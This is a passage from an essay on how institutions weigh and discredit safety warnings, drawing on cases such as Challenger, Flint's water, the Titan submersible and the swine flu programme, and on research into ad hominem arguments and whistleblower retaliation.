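The fuller flight record was stronger evidence that cold was linked to seal damage than the two flights everyone had argued about. The Commission counted seal damage on three of the 20 earlier flights launched at 66°F or above, and on all four launched at lower temperatures. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had failed to show this pattern. None of the 13 charts they sent to NASA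 plotted damage against temperature for every flight, including the undamaged ones. Tufte drew such a chart, which showed that the temperature forecast for Challenger was far below that of the coldest earlier launch.

Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tufte's chart was wrong on both axes. It used temperatures that the engineers did not have that night, and treated air temperatures as O-ring temperatures. It also tracked the wrong kind of damage, because the engineers were worried about gas getting past the rings. This is a good defence against the charge that the engineers overlooked a chart they could easily have drawn. Tufte is still right that undamaged flights were part of the evidence. But even a perfect chart would have had no points below 53°F, so a manager who insisted on proof of failure could have rejected it too. The laboratory test addressed the cold directly.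 Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, later made the same point at a public hearing by clamping a piece of O-ring and putting it in iced water. It did not spring back when he took it out and released it.

### Flint's water

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the local river to save money. It did not add the chemicals that stop corrosive water from dissolving lead out of pipes. For months officials told residents that the water was safe. One resident, LeeAnne Walters, contacted the EPA and reached Miguel Del Toral, a regulations manager in its Chicago office.

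Del Toral (2015) reported lead in Flint's tap water to his superiors in *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan*, an interim report dated 24 June. The federal government requires action when more than a tenth of sampled homes exceed 15 parts of lead per billion. A test at Walters's home had found 397, and later samples exceeded 13,000. Her indoor pipes were plastic, so the lead probably came from the pipe connecting the house to the main. Del Toral also warned that the city told people to run their taps before taking a sample, which can flush out lead and lower the reading.

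The lack of water treatment affected everyone in Flint, although one contaminated house did not prove a citywide problem. According to Michigan Public (2016), the EPA held that Flint had to treat its water, while state officials wanted time to assess the new source first, so people drank untreated water while the state collected evidence. Del Toral said he had already discussed all of the memo's points with the state's environmental department. Yet the department's spokesman, Brad Wurfel, said that anyone worried about lead "can relax". After EPA officials told the department that the memo should not have been released, Wurfel called Del Toral a "rogue employee". Whether Del Toral had permission to share a draft has no bearing on whether Flint was treating its water, which the state could have checked with one call to the plant.

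The EPA did little to correct the impression. Its regional director, Susan Hedman, apologised to Flint's mayor for the memo, and the agency said nothing publicly about the "rogue" label (Flint Water Study, *New FOIA E-mail With Michigan Health Department's Response to Dennis Muchmore's email*, 2016). Anyone who asked her office for a second opinion might well have been reassured. The EPA's inspector general later concluded that the agency had the facts and the legal power to step in as early as June 2015, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2016).

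In September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, compared children's blood tests from before and after the switch. Figures she and her colleagues later published showed that the share of children under five with high lead levels had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%, and from 4.0% to 10.6% in the neighbourhoods with the worst water. The state disputed her results at first, but its health department found a similar rise when staff reanalysed its blood tests for the whole city. On 8 October the governor announced that Flint would return to its old supply. A task force he had appointed put the blame primarily on the state in its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016).

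Officials accepted Hanna-Attisha's finding in about two weeks, after resisting Del Toral's for more than three months. It helped that researchers at Virginia Tech had by then found lead in many other homes, and that the state could check her claim against its own records. But she also showed that more children had lead in their blood, whereas Del Toral had shown only that the water could poison them. Under a rule that requires proof of harm, officials can act on evidence like hers but not on a warning that shows only a risk.

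### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, nearly 4,000 metres down, in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, inspected the vessel, called Titan, and gave his superiors a written list of defects. His main complaint was that nobody had scanned the hull for hidden flaws. OceanGate intended to rely on sensors to detect the sound of fibres breaking, but Lochridge argued that these might give a warning only milliseconds before the hull collapsed. He also said that the maker of the viewing window would certify it to only 1,300 metres.

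OceanGate fired Lochridge within days. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that handles many whistleblower cases. OceanGate then sued him for revealing confidential information, and he sued it for wrongful dismissal. In court, OceanGate said that he was not an engineer and had refused to accept its chief engineer's assurances. Doubts about his qualifications might have been a reason to ask someone better qualified to examine the hull, but the company did not want an outside body to do it. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, believed that certification held back innovation, and he told another critic that he was tired of "baseless cries" that he would kill someone. The two sides settled late in 2018, and Lochridge dropped his OSHA complaint.

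Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and the four other people on board. The hull that Lochridge saw had cracked in 2019 and been replaced, so he had not identified the exact flaw that destroyed the vessel, but his objection to trusting the sensors applied to both hulls. During a dive in 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a change in the hull afterwards, but OceanGate kept using it. Rush had set every alert threshold himself and opposed fitting an audible alarm, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the US Coast Guard's 2025 report.

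Lochridge told the Coast Guard's investigators that an accident had been "inevitable", as Michigan Public (2025) reports. His 2018 inspection is much better evidence of what he knew, because anyone could say that after the accident. The Coast Guard concluded that the disaster was preventable. It counted the lawsuit among the ways OceanGate had intimidated staff who raised concerns, according to DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025). The Coast Guard also found that OSHA had not properly followed up the complaint. OceanGate might have complied with the rules or given up its Titanic trips if the agencies had worked together, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*. A competent engineer with a scanner and permission to use it on the hull could have checked Lochridge's claim in 2018.

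### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project, reportedly took this very seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. On that view, the people who wanted to build the bomb had to show that it would not ignite the air.

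Hans Bethe, another of the physicists at Berkeley, soon worked out that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, and Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, mainly as radiation. In 1946 Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation. They divided the losses by the gains and called the result the safety factor, so anything above 1 means that the reaction dies out. Even on assumptions that favoured ignition, the factor never fell below about 1.6. It came that low only at around 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air.

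The physicists wrote this report a year after the first nuclear test, so it cannot have been the basis for going ahead with the test. They acknowledged that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation, and they recommended further work. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the science administrator James Conant saw the flash at the July 1945 test and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Time reported that Bethe later told a US Senate committee that ignition by atomic bombs seemed "extremely unlikely".

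Teller's warning was a false alarm, and his colleagues handled it well. He described a mechanism that other physicists could calculate, so nobody had to decide whether he was reliable or excitable. But everyone who checked the argument was working on the bomb, and physicists in that field sometimes overlooked a reaction. In 1954, American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. With the whole atmosphere at stake, it would have been worth asking a few physicists outside the project to look for a similar mistake.

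### The swine flu programme

The US government believed its experts at once when they recommended vaccinating the whole country against a new flu in 1976. The flu had appeared at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and by then only one soldier there had died of it and about a dozen had gone to hospital. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg commissioned by the next health secretary, reports that the health secretary at the time, David Mathews, thought any chance of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic required action. President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected, and nobody did.

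Under Mathews's rule, opponents of the programme would have had to prove that a pandemic was impossible, which no one could do for a new virus. Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, favoured making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. That would have provided most of the protection without exposing anyone to side effects in the meantime, but the officials never seriously considered it. Vaccination began in October, although no outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix. Neustadt and Fineberg blame overconfidence in theories built on meagre evidence, and too little questioning of the scientists' logic.

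One government scientist, J. Anthony Morris, did object in public. Morris, who studied flu vaccines at the Food and Drug Administration, said that the swine flu vaccine would probably not work and might be dangerous. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Flu Flop*, his boss asked a panel of vaccine experts, many of whom Morris had often criticised, to judge his performance as a scientist. The panel called most of his experiments irrelevant or badly done. An independent hearing examiner thought his offences minor and advised a suspension of at most five days, but the agency's commissioner overruled the examiner and dismissed Morris in July 1976. The Bangor Daily News' *Vaccine expert J. Anthony Morris dies at 95* (2014) notes that proceedings against him for insubordination had been going on for a long time, so the swine flu dispute was not the only cause. The panel's verdict on his past experiments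 could not show whether the new vaccine was safe.

Morris was partly right. The government suspended the programme in December after some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Investigators found that vaccination made the syndrome about 11 times as likely, though the risk was still around 1 in 105,000. No epidemic came, so nobody learned how well the vaccine would have worked against one. Morris had questioned flu vaccines for years, so a listener in 1976 had reason to give his doubts less weight than the same doubts from a scientist who usually supported vaccination.

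The government may have been right to prepare for a pandemic even though none came. If there was a 2% chance of an epidemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, and vaccination could prevent half of those deaths, vaccination would save 5,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but officials needed real estimates like them to compare vaccinating at once with storing the vaccine. Treating any chance above zero as enough reason to vaccinate makes that comparison look unnecessary.

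### Who had to prove what

| Warning | What happened while the question was open | Who checked the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | After a short pause, sales continued | Seven experts for seven months, then mostly the industry |
| Challenger | NASA launched | Managers, in one evening |
| Flint | Untreated water kept flowing | Outside researchers, then the state |
| Titan | OceanGate kept diving | No outside body before the accident |
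| Burning atmosphere | Work on the bomb continued | The bomb's own physicists |
| Swine flu | Vaccination began | Official advisers, with little questioning |

The burden of proof is most harmful when it falls on people who cannot get the evidence. OceanGate owned the hull that Lochridge wanted scanned. Henderson told the 1925 conference that the makers of leaded petrol had asked him to investigate it as early as 1922, but dropped the idea after he insisted on working without interference. It makes sense to expect whichever side controls the evidence to produce it. Having to show that its hull was sound would have given OceanGate a reason to scan it, instead of a reason to avoid a scan and wait for critics to prove a defect.

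Putting the whole burden of proof on the makers of a technology has drawbacks too, because nobody can prove that anything is completely safe. A Pennsylvania health official complained at the 1925 conference that banning leaded petrol on such grounds would mean banning lead paint and car batteries as well. A trial of the swine flu vaccine in 5,000 people would have had less than a 5% chance of producing even one case of a side effect that strikes 1 in 105,000. A government that required makers to rule out such risks could hardly approve any vaccine, including one needed to stop a real pandemic.

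A regulator can avoid both extremes by allowing a technology for a limited time while someone independent collects the missing evidence. The experts who cleared leaded petrol in 1926 came close to this by asking for further government research. But they did not make sales depend on it, so the company lost nothing when the research never took place.

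## How are people who raise alarms discredited, and does it work?

Michigan's environmental department answered a memo about Flint's untreated water by calling its writer a "rogue employee", and OceanGate told a court that the man who wanted its hull scanned was not an engineer. Researchers who study whistleblowers have recorded many such replies. Typically, the organisation gradually shifts its attention from the alleged danger to the person who reported it.

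### From the warning to the warner

Most whistleblowers start by telling someone at work. Devine and Maassarani, in *The Corporate Whistleblower's Survival Guide*, cite a 2010 report that found 46% had gone to their supervisor and only 4% outside the company. They wrote the guide for the Government Accountability Project, an American group that gives whistleblowers legal help, so they mostly see cases that went badly. They write that when an employee goes public, people soon start arguing about whether the employer punished the employee unfairly. That argument focuses on the employee's personality and work record, so even a sympathetic audience can spend months on it without asking whether the original report was true.

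A manager who wants to discredit an employee can start with performance reviews. Jennifer Long told Congress about abuses at the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, where she worked. Her office spent a year documenting 33 alleged shortcomings, including untidy writing in her appointment book, and then fired her. The political scientist C. Fred Alford tells her story in *Whistleblowers* (2001), according to a review on the Australian researcher Brian Martin's website, Suppression of dissent. A year of close watching would reveal faults in almost anyone, so the list is weak evidence against Long unless the office watched her colleagues just as closely.

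Managers may also call the employee "disgruntled", which turns any past quarrel at work into a motive for lying. Often they then isolate the employee. Alford describes a chemist at a state environmental agency who told a state senator that his boss would not let him testify about untested well water near toxic dumps. The agency fired him. When the civil service commission made the agency take him back, it gave him no work and put him in a former janitor's closet. An employee isolated in this way has lost access to the files and colleagues that could confirm the story.

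Some employers send whistleblowers to a psychiatrist. Jean Lennane (1994), herself a psychiatrist, warned Australian doctors that employers may do this to show that the employee is unbalanced or to get medical grounds for dismissal. If a sympathetic doctor certifies that stress at work has made a patient too anxious to do the job, the employer can present the certificate as proof that the patient's concerns are irrational.

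Attacks on whistleblowers can also extend to their private lives. Two researchers interviewed 22 whistleblowers in the United States and Europe, including a Swiss man who had accused his bank of helping rich clients evade tax. He said private detectives had watched his family and the bank had smeared him in the press. Prosecutors also demanded that he undergo three psychiatric evaluations, which he refused because he felt healthy and could not bring a lawyer or an independent psychologist. A court later reprimanded the bank for intimidating the family.

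Many employers never try to discredit the person who raises an alarm. According to *Whistleblowing the inside story*, a British study, they tend to ignore junior workers, while more senior workers are more likely to be dismissed.

### Who ends up in the studies

Lennane (1993), in *Whistleblowing*, surveyed 25 men and 10 women in Australia who had exposed corruption or a danger to the public. All 35 had suffered for it. For 29, the victimisation began immediately after their first, internal complaint. Employers dismissed eight and demoted ten, and ten resigned or retired early because the treatment had made them ill. Seventeen had considered suicide. In most cases the malpractice continued unchanged.

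These figures cannot show how often whistleblowers suffer, because Lennane's subjects had contacted Whistleblowers Australia, a support group, after a publicity campaign. Employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the hazard had no reason to get in touch. If 1,000 employees report hazards and employers punish 50 of them severely, a support group could easily find 35 people who had all suffered. Lennane also had a personal stake in the subject. According to *Gaslighting whistleblowers*, she was the group's first president and had lost a government job after speaking out about cuts to mental health services.

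Alford talked to whistleblowers and sat in on their support groups. He concluded that nearly all of them are destroyed, losing their careers, their trust in other people and often their families. Martin admires Alford's book but objects that he filtered out many of the people who contact such groups, including those with dubious claims and those who speak up to protect themselves. The researchers who interviewed the Swiss banker found people through web searches, whistleblower networks and interviewees' contacts. They read court transcripts and press reports but interviewed no employers.

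Larger surveys help only a little. Iain Kennedy, who chairs the British Medical Association (BMA) in Scotland and is a whistleblower himself, received 436 replies to an online survey of its members. About half had experience of whistleblowing, and only 17% were satisfied with how their organisation had responded, according to the BMA's *Bullied and blacklisted*. The Doctor reports that some said their employer had questioned their mental state. Doctors with a bad experience were probably more likely to reply. A review of research on health care, *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, notes that little is known about what share of reports leads to retaliation or to a good response.

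The interviews are much better evidence of how employers discredit people than of how often they do it. Bankers, a chemist and a tax official in different countries describe much the same treatment, and they are unlikely to have invented it independently. But people who meet in support groups may learn to describe their experiences in the same terms.

### How distress becomes evidence

One of the 22 interviewees, a senior executive in charge of risk at a large British bank, repeatedly warned about dangerous lending, and the bank made him redundant. The bank's own audit firm then wrote a report that was supposed to examine the lending, but it focused on him and concluded that he was difficult, unreasonable and overly emotional. He told the interviewers that in the following months he drank heavily, could not sleep and could not think straight, so someone meeting him for the first time then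 might have thought the auditors were right.

Retaliation makes the whistleblower ill, and the illness makes the charge of instability look true, which seems to justify more retaliation. Another interviewee, who had reported money laundering at an American firm, said he was at home going over the dispute all day while his managers had other work to think about. He admitted that this made him somewhat paranoid. Several people hid their anger for fear that any outburst would count against them. But a whistleblower who sues for the harm has to prove it, and the medical records used as evidence can also help the employer's lawyers. Three interviewees, including the risk executive, eventually gave up and settled.

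Retraction Watch's *How institutions gaslight whistleblowers* (2018) describes a paper by Kathy Ahern, who argues that gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own sense of reality, traumatises whistleblowers more than the reprisals do. If the gaslighting succeeds, the whistleblower may start to agree with the employer.

Distress that begins after retaliation is not evidence about whether a report written earlier was correct. If dismissal and isolation upset mistaken whistleblowers as much as correct ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the distress doesn't help distinguish between them. An employer who says the distress came first should be able to point to signs of it from before the disclosure.

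Whistleblowers who come to researchers' attention tend to have poor mental health. A Dutch study, *Mental health problems among whistleblowers* (2019), compared 27 of them with groups that included 135 matched controls, 130 cancer patients and 1,026 members of the general population. About 48% of the whistleblowers had clinical levels of problems such as anxiety and depression, far more than in the general population. Because the sample was so small, the true figure for similar whistleblowers could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 66%. The sample also included only difficult cases. According to Medical Xpress (2018), all 27 had complained internally without result before going outside the organisation, and the researchers invited them through bodies that deal with whistleblowers.

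None of these studies can separate cause from effect, because none measured anyone's mental health before the disclosure. Retaliation may have caused the distress, but so may the discovery that a trusted employer was breaking the law, and some people may have been anxious already. In Lennane's survey, the 29 people with stress-related symptoms recalled having an average of 5.3 symptoms when they spoke up and had 3.6 when surveyed. Fifteen people were on long-term medication that they had not taken before. That pattern fits an illness brought on by events, but it relies on people's memories of a terrible period. For *Reporting Misconduct*, McDonald sent a questionnaire to 500 Australian nurses and compared those who had reported misconduct with those who had not. This comparison can help separate the strain of reporting misconduct from the strain of knowing about it, but the nurses chose whether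 to report, and anxiety may have affected that choice.

A better study would test the health of a whole workforce and wait for some employees to report problems. Researchers could then compare how health changed among whistleblowers who were punished, whistleblowers whose managers listened, and colleagues who saw the same problem but kept quiet.

### When the employer has a point

Companies in NAVEX's collection substantiated fewer than half of the allegations on which they reached a finding, so an employer's doubts about a report are often justified. A false accusation can also end a career. In *Whistleblowing or professional assassination* (1998), a hospital consultant describes having to stop work after 18 years because two colleagues challenged his competence, mainly over a small number of cases from the previous five years. He says he did not know of their concerns until they went to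 the hospital's executive. His account is as one-sided as any whistleblower's, but it shows why an employer also has obligations to the accused.

Some whistleblowers are hard to work with. Tom Mueller, who wrote a book about them, told Kirkus Reviews that they are often "prickly or difficult" and that some would be nightmares to share an office with. A manager who calls a whistleblower difficult in a performance review may be telling the truth.

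Retaliation against a whistleblower is a reason to investigate the employer's conduct, but it does little to show whether the allegation is true. Campaigners sometimes mistakenly treat it as proof. Lennane (1995), in *The canary down the mine*, argued that a crushing reaction to a junior whistleblower means that the whole organisation is corrupt. But managers who know that an accusation is false may also react furiously, especially if it could ruin them.

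An investigator can assess a report by first writing down what it alleges in checkable terms, such as which weld failed which test on which date. If the records and other witnesses confirm the allegation, the reporter's motives hardly matter, because an engineer who is bitter about a missed promotion can still be right. If they don't confirm it, the investigator has to distinguish a mistake from malice, which depends on what the reporter knew at the time. Altering a document or leaving out a known test result points to malice. Someone who included results that weakened their own complaint was probably sincere.

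The dates of an employer's criticisms help in judging them. One criticism of someone's work from two years before the disclosure is stronger evidence than 33 from the year after it. Lennane advised doctors who were unsure whether a patient was really inefficient to ask colleagues and previous supervisors, not the manager the patient had accused. The patient's manner is a much poorer guide, because an honest person and a liar might both cry under interrogation. One Scottish doctor in Kennedy's survey spoke of people who had complained being "interrogated while in tears".

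### Do the attacks change minds?

An attack on a whistleblower can delay an investigation or force a settlement even if nobody believes it. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attacks also persuade people. It gave 439 American students a series of short scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure, so that few participants would already have a firm opinion.

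Each student read 12 test claims, six alone and six with an attack attached, each of a different kind. For the foot powder claim, the attack on the data was that the study had no control group. Two other attacks cited an official investigation that found the researcher had made up data, in this research for one and in an earlier paper for the other. The remaining three were that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years, that his degree came from a university with very low standards, and that many colleagues felt he was sloppy. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale and were told to judge whether it was true, not what they thought of the researcher. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States.

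The table gives the average loss of support, in points, compared with the same claim on its own. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, which divides the loss by the spread of people's scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the data | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Faked data in this research | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Faked data in earlier research | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
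| Conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Poor education | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Sloppiness | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

Mentioning a consultancy did about as much damage as pointing out a serious flaw in the study. The differences among the four effective attacks could be due to chance. Remarks about education and sloppiness had no detectable effect in either group. Accusing the researcher of faking the study's data, which attacks both the researcher and the evidence, did no more damage than criticising the evidence alone. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a single attack may remove most of the trust there is to lose.

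They also suggest that people care more about a scientist's integrity than about ability. A simpler explanation may be that the attacks on integrity were more specific. The misconduct charges cited an official inquiry and the conflict of interest charge named a specific job, whereas the charge of sloppiness was little more than gossip. A detailed accusation of incompetence, such as that an engineer misread the same gauge twice last year, might have done much more harm.

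Scientists may respond differently from the public. Barnes and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Wolters and others, in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods as much more important to credibility than the source of funding. But those scientists were reporting what mattered to them, and the participants who gave the foot powder consultant lower ratings might also have said, if asked, that methods matter more than funding.

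The experiment is only a rough guide to what happens to whistleblowers. Participants had no reason to doubt the attacks and heard no reply to them, whereas a company has an interest in discrediting its critic, and the critic can answer back. The researchers who were attacked in the experiment were also not employees warning about their own employer. None of the six attacks alleged mental illness, bad temper or a grudge, so the results cannot show whether calling an engineer unstable works. They do suggest that a company would gain more by saying the engineer would profit from the warning than by calling the engineer careless.

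People may find personal abuse more acceptable when it looks like a question about expertise. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments in which people read short dialogues and rated how reasonable the second speaker's reply was on a seven-point scale. Participants rated an abusive reply as less unreasonable when it took the form of a challenge to the first speaker's authority. People can think a remark is fair without being persuaded by it, but the finding may explain why a company attracts less protest by calling a critic unqualified than by calling the critic mad, even if its concern about qualifications is insincere.

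## When is a remark about the person a reason to doubt the warning?

A remark about the person is a reason to doubt the warning only if the fact it reports makes the warning less likely to be right. If an engineer has twice invented test results, nobody should take a third set on trust, but an irritating voice doesn't make her results any worse. Listeners who ignore all personal remarks will believe people who fake results, though heeding every remark would lead them to throw away good information for irrelevant reasons.

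### Attacks on character, consistency and motive

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career classifying ad hominem arguments. In *Dialectical Argumentation with Argumentation Schemes*, Verheij (2002) counts 21 patterns in Walton's 1998 book on the subject and names three main types: direct, circumstantial and bias.

In a direct attack, which textbooks call abusive, a critic argues that we should not accept someone's argument because that person has a bad character. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, thinks the word "abusive" is misleading, because lawyers reasonably attack a witness's honesty in cross-examination. He suggests asking how good the evidence for the charge is, and whether character matters to the question at issue. He also asks whether the critic wants to reject the claim outright or only to give the speaker's word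 less weight. Usually only giving it less weight is defensible.

Some attacks on a speaker can be refuted by checking the facts. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, one critic described him as an entry-level employee. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called this absurd, since Coxon had already worked on a technical team at OpenAI for over two years. Marcus had no need to defend Coxon, whose prediction he thinks is wrong. He added that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of his claims but not others, which is much more useful for judging a speaker than a job title.

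A circumstantial attack alleges that someone's conduct contradicts their words. In Walton's example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child replies, "So much for your argument against smoking!" The child may fairly wonder whether the parent is sincere, but cigarettes cause disease whether or not the parent smokes. The parent may also have an explanation, such as addiction. An engineer who warns about a technology while still building it faces the same challenge. She might answer that if she quit, a careless replacement would do more harm. If she has no answer, listeners can reasonably doubt her sincerity, but they still have no reason to doubt test results that others have repeated.

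A bias attack alleges that the speaker has an interest in the conclusion. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, imagine Wilma, who argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider this a valuable contribution, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her job, but not a refutation. Poisoning the well is an extreme form of this attack, in which the critic calls someone so biased or dishonest that nothing they say could ever count. This goes too far, because even a known liar may have a document that others can authenticate.

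If Wilma changed sides and called acid rain a serious problem, critics could still attack her, this time as a hypocrite for helping to run a coal company. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma. Technical insiders often face it. Critics ask those who stay in the job why they are building something dangerous, and call those who resign disgruntled or out of date. Krabbe and Walton conclude that such attacks can shift the burden of proof onto the speaker, but that the speaker must have some way to meet it. Wilma could cite an independent investigation, for example. A listener can also ask whether the critic would have found fault whichever side the insider took, because criticism that would have been made either way gives no information about the danger.

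In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock goes further and denies that the fallacy exists. He argues that a fallacy must always be a mistake in reasoning, whereas real personal attacks are either relevant or not reasoning at all. When the actress Brigitte Bardot campaigned against the Canadian seal hunt, a fur industry executive wrote to a newspaper about her convictions for inciting hatred. Press reports had attributed only an appeal to Bardot, not an argument, and she got attention mainly because she was famous. Hitchcock therefore thinks questioning her standing was relevant.

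His example of an attack that is not reasoning comes from the Canadian parliament in 1970. The prime minister said a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. An MP named Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, said it could make the flight with the proper stops. The prime minister replied that it would not have to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. This joke about drinking let the prime minister avoid admitting that Hees, who knew the plane, was right. Walton and Hitchcock disagree about what to call a fallacy, but on either view a listener can respond to the joke by going back to the question about the plane.

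### What a speaker's character can affect

These examples fit the rule that applied to Saunders's speech to the senators. Facts about a speaker can affect how much to trust their testimony, but not whether a stated argument's premises are true or its conclusion follows from them.

A remark about the person is hard to judge when outsiders have to take the argument's premises on trust. Suppose an engineer argues that nobody has scanned a submersible's hull, that an unscanned hull may hide serious flaws, and that the vessel is therefore unsafe for passengers. Anyone can follow the argument, but only people with access to the company's records can tell whether the hull was scanned. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that speakers often offer such premises as testimony. Evidence that the engineer is dishonest is then a good reason to withhold belief from the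 premise, and so from the conclusion. If nobody did scan the hull, the argument is as sound as before, but the listener has lost a reason to think so. The company can settle the matter by producing a scan.

In Bondy's example, Carla says she cannot have stolen her sister Marla's shoes because she was asleep. Their mother believes Carla because she has never known her to lie, while Marla often makes things up. Marla complains that their mother is biased. Their mother is biased in the sense that she holds Marla to a harsher standard, but her experience with the two girls justifies it. A company could defend its doubts about an engineer in the same way if it had a record of her false reports.

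Bondy doubts that a remark about the speaker can ever count against the step from premises to conclusion. This is right if the listener can follow the step. But most people could not check the physicists' calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so they had to trust the mathematics as well as the data. Learning that a physicist often made errors in algebra would have given them a reason for doubt, though not to another physicist who had worked through every line.

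An argument can also mislead when all its premises are true. An engineer who describes four failed tests and leaves out 40 successful ones has said nothing false. If she has hidden inconvenient results before, a listener who has confirmed the four failures should still ask whether she left anything out. Facts about a speaker can therefore be relevant to anything the listener takes on trust, including the accuracy of the premises, the difficult steps in the argument and the completeness of the evidence. The speaker's character matters less as the listener checks more of these.

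### "They are too worked up"

People often dismiss a warning by describing the warner's emotional state. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, an article about Coxon's resignation, has an example in its title. Such remarks usually leave out most of the argument. In full, "they are too worked up" would be something like this:

1. The engineer is very agitated.
2. The agitation came before her belief in the danger and helped to cause it.
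3. Agitation of this kind makes people more likely to see a danger that is not there.
4. The listener is relying on her judgement, and not on something others can check.
5. Her warning therefore deserves less weight.

Critics of an insider's warning tend to offer evidence only that she is agitated, often just from a television interview. People who know her usual manner would be better witnesses. To show that the agitation came before the belief, a critic needs earlier evidence, such as messages in which she predicted disaster before seeing any test results. If she was cheerful until the results arrived, the belief probably caused the agitation.

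Even if an engineer was agitated before she became concerned, the agitation may not have distorted her judgement. The best evidence would be her own record, if she has raised alarms before. An investigator could compare how often she was right when she was upset and when she was calm. Evidence about people in general is weaker, and it has to concern a similar task. A finding that anxious people overestimate the risk of flying would not show that an anxious engineer misreads pressure gauges. Her state of mind hardly matters if someone else can read the gauge.

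Suppose the critic can prove all of this. In the earlier example, a warning raised the chance of danger from 5% to 13.6%. Say this engineer's temperament makes her warn in 50% of safe cases instead of 20%, while she still warns in 60% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 (60/20) to 1.2 (60/50). Odds of 1 to 19 become 1.2 to 19, so the chance of danger after her warning is about 5.9%.

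The remark cancels nearly all of the warning's weight, but it is not evidence that the technology is safe. The listener's estimate of the chance of disaster returns almost to the 5% she started with, and she has no reason to go lower. To justify a lower estimate, the critic would have to show that the engineer warns more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, which would be very unusual. Even if the engineer is hysterical, it is a mistake to conclude from this that there is nothing to worry about. If a 5% chance of disaster was too high to accept before the warning, it is still too high after the remark.

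If a critic cannot prove the charge, the listener should discount the warning only partly. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer has this temperament, the chance that she would warn about a safe technology is 35%, halfway between 20% and 50%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.7, and the chance of danger is about 8.3%.

The calculation also assumed that her temperament makes her no better at spotting real dangers. If worry leads her to run extra checks, she might warn in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. She would raise more false alarms than her calmer colleagues, but the likelihood ratio would still be 3, so each of her warnings would deserve as much belief as one of theirs. A critic who shows that she raises a lot of false alarms would also have to show that she doesn't catch proportionally more real dangers.

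### "They are neurodivergent"

Neurodivergent people have a neurological profile, such as autism or ADHD, that differs from the majority's. Someone who offers this as a reason to doubt a warning needs the following premises:

1. The engineer has a particular trait, such as autism.
2. People with that trait are more likely than others to mistake a safe technology for a dangerous one, and are not correspondingly better at spotting real dangers.
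3. The same is true of people with this engineer's training and record.
4. The listener is relying on her judgement.

A critic who cites an engineer's trait as a reason to doubt her warning has to name the trait and the error they think it caused. Evidence of the trait should be a diagnosis or the engineer's own statement, not a guess based on how she makes eye contact. "Neurodivergent" is too broad to be much use here because it includes conditions such as dyslexia, which might lead someone to misread a word but would not make them misjudge how a hull behaves under pressure.

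To find out whether a trait makes false alarms more likely, researchers need to compare people with and without it on a similar task. Differences in reading faces or enjoying social events don't answer that question. The size of the difference matters too. If people with the trait warned in 22% of safe cases instead of 20%, the chance of danger after a warning would fall only from 13.6% to about 12.6%. A trait could also make someone's warnings more informative, as it might if it made her less inclined to agree with an optimistic majority.

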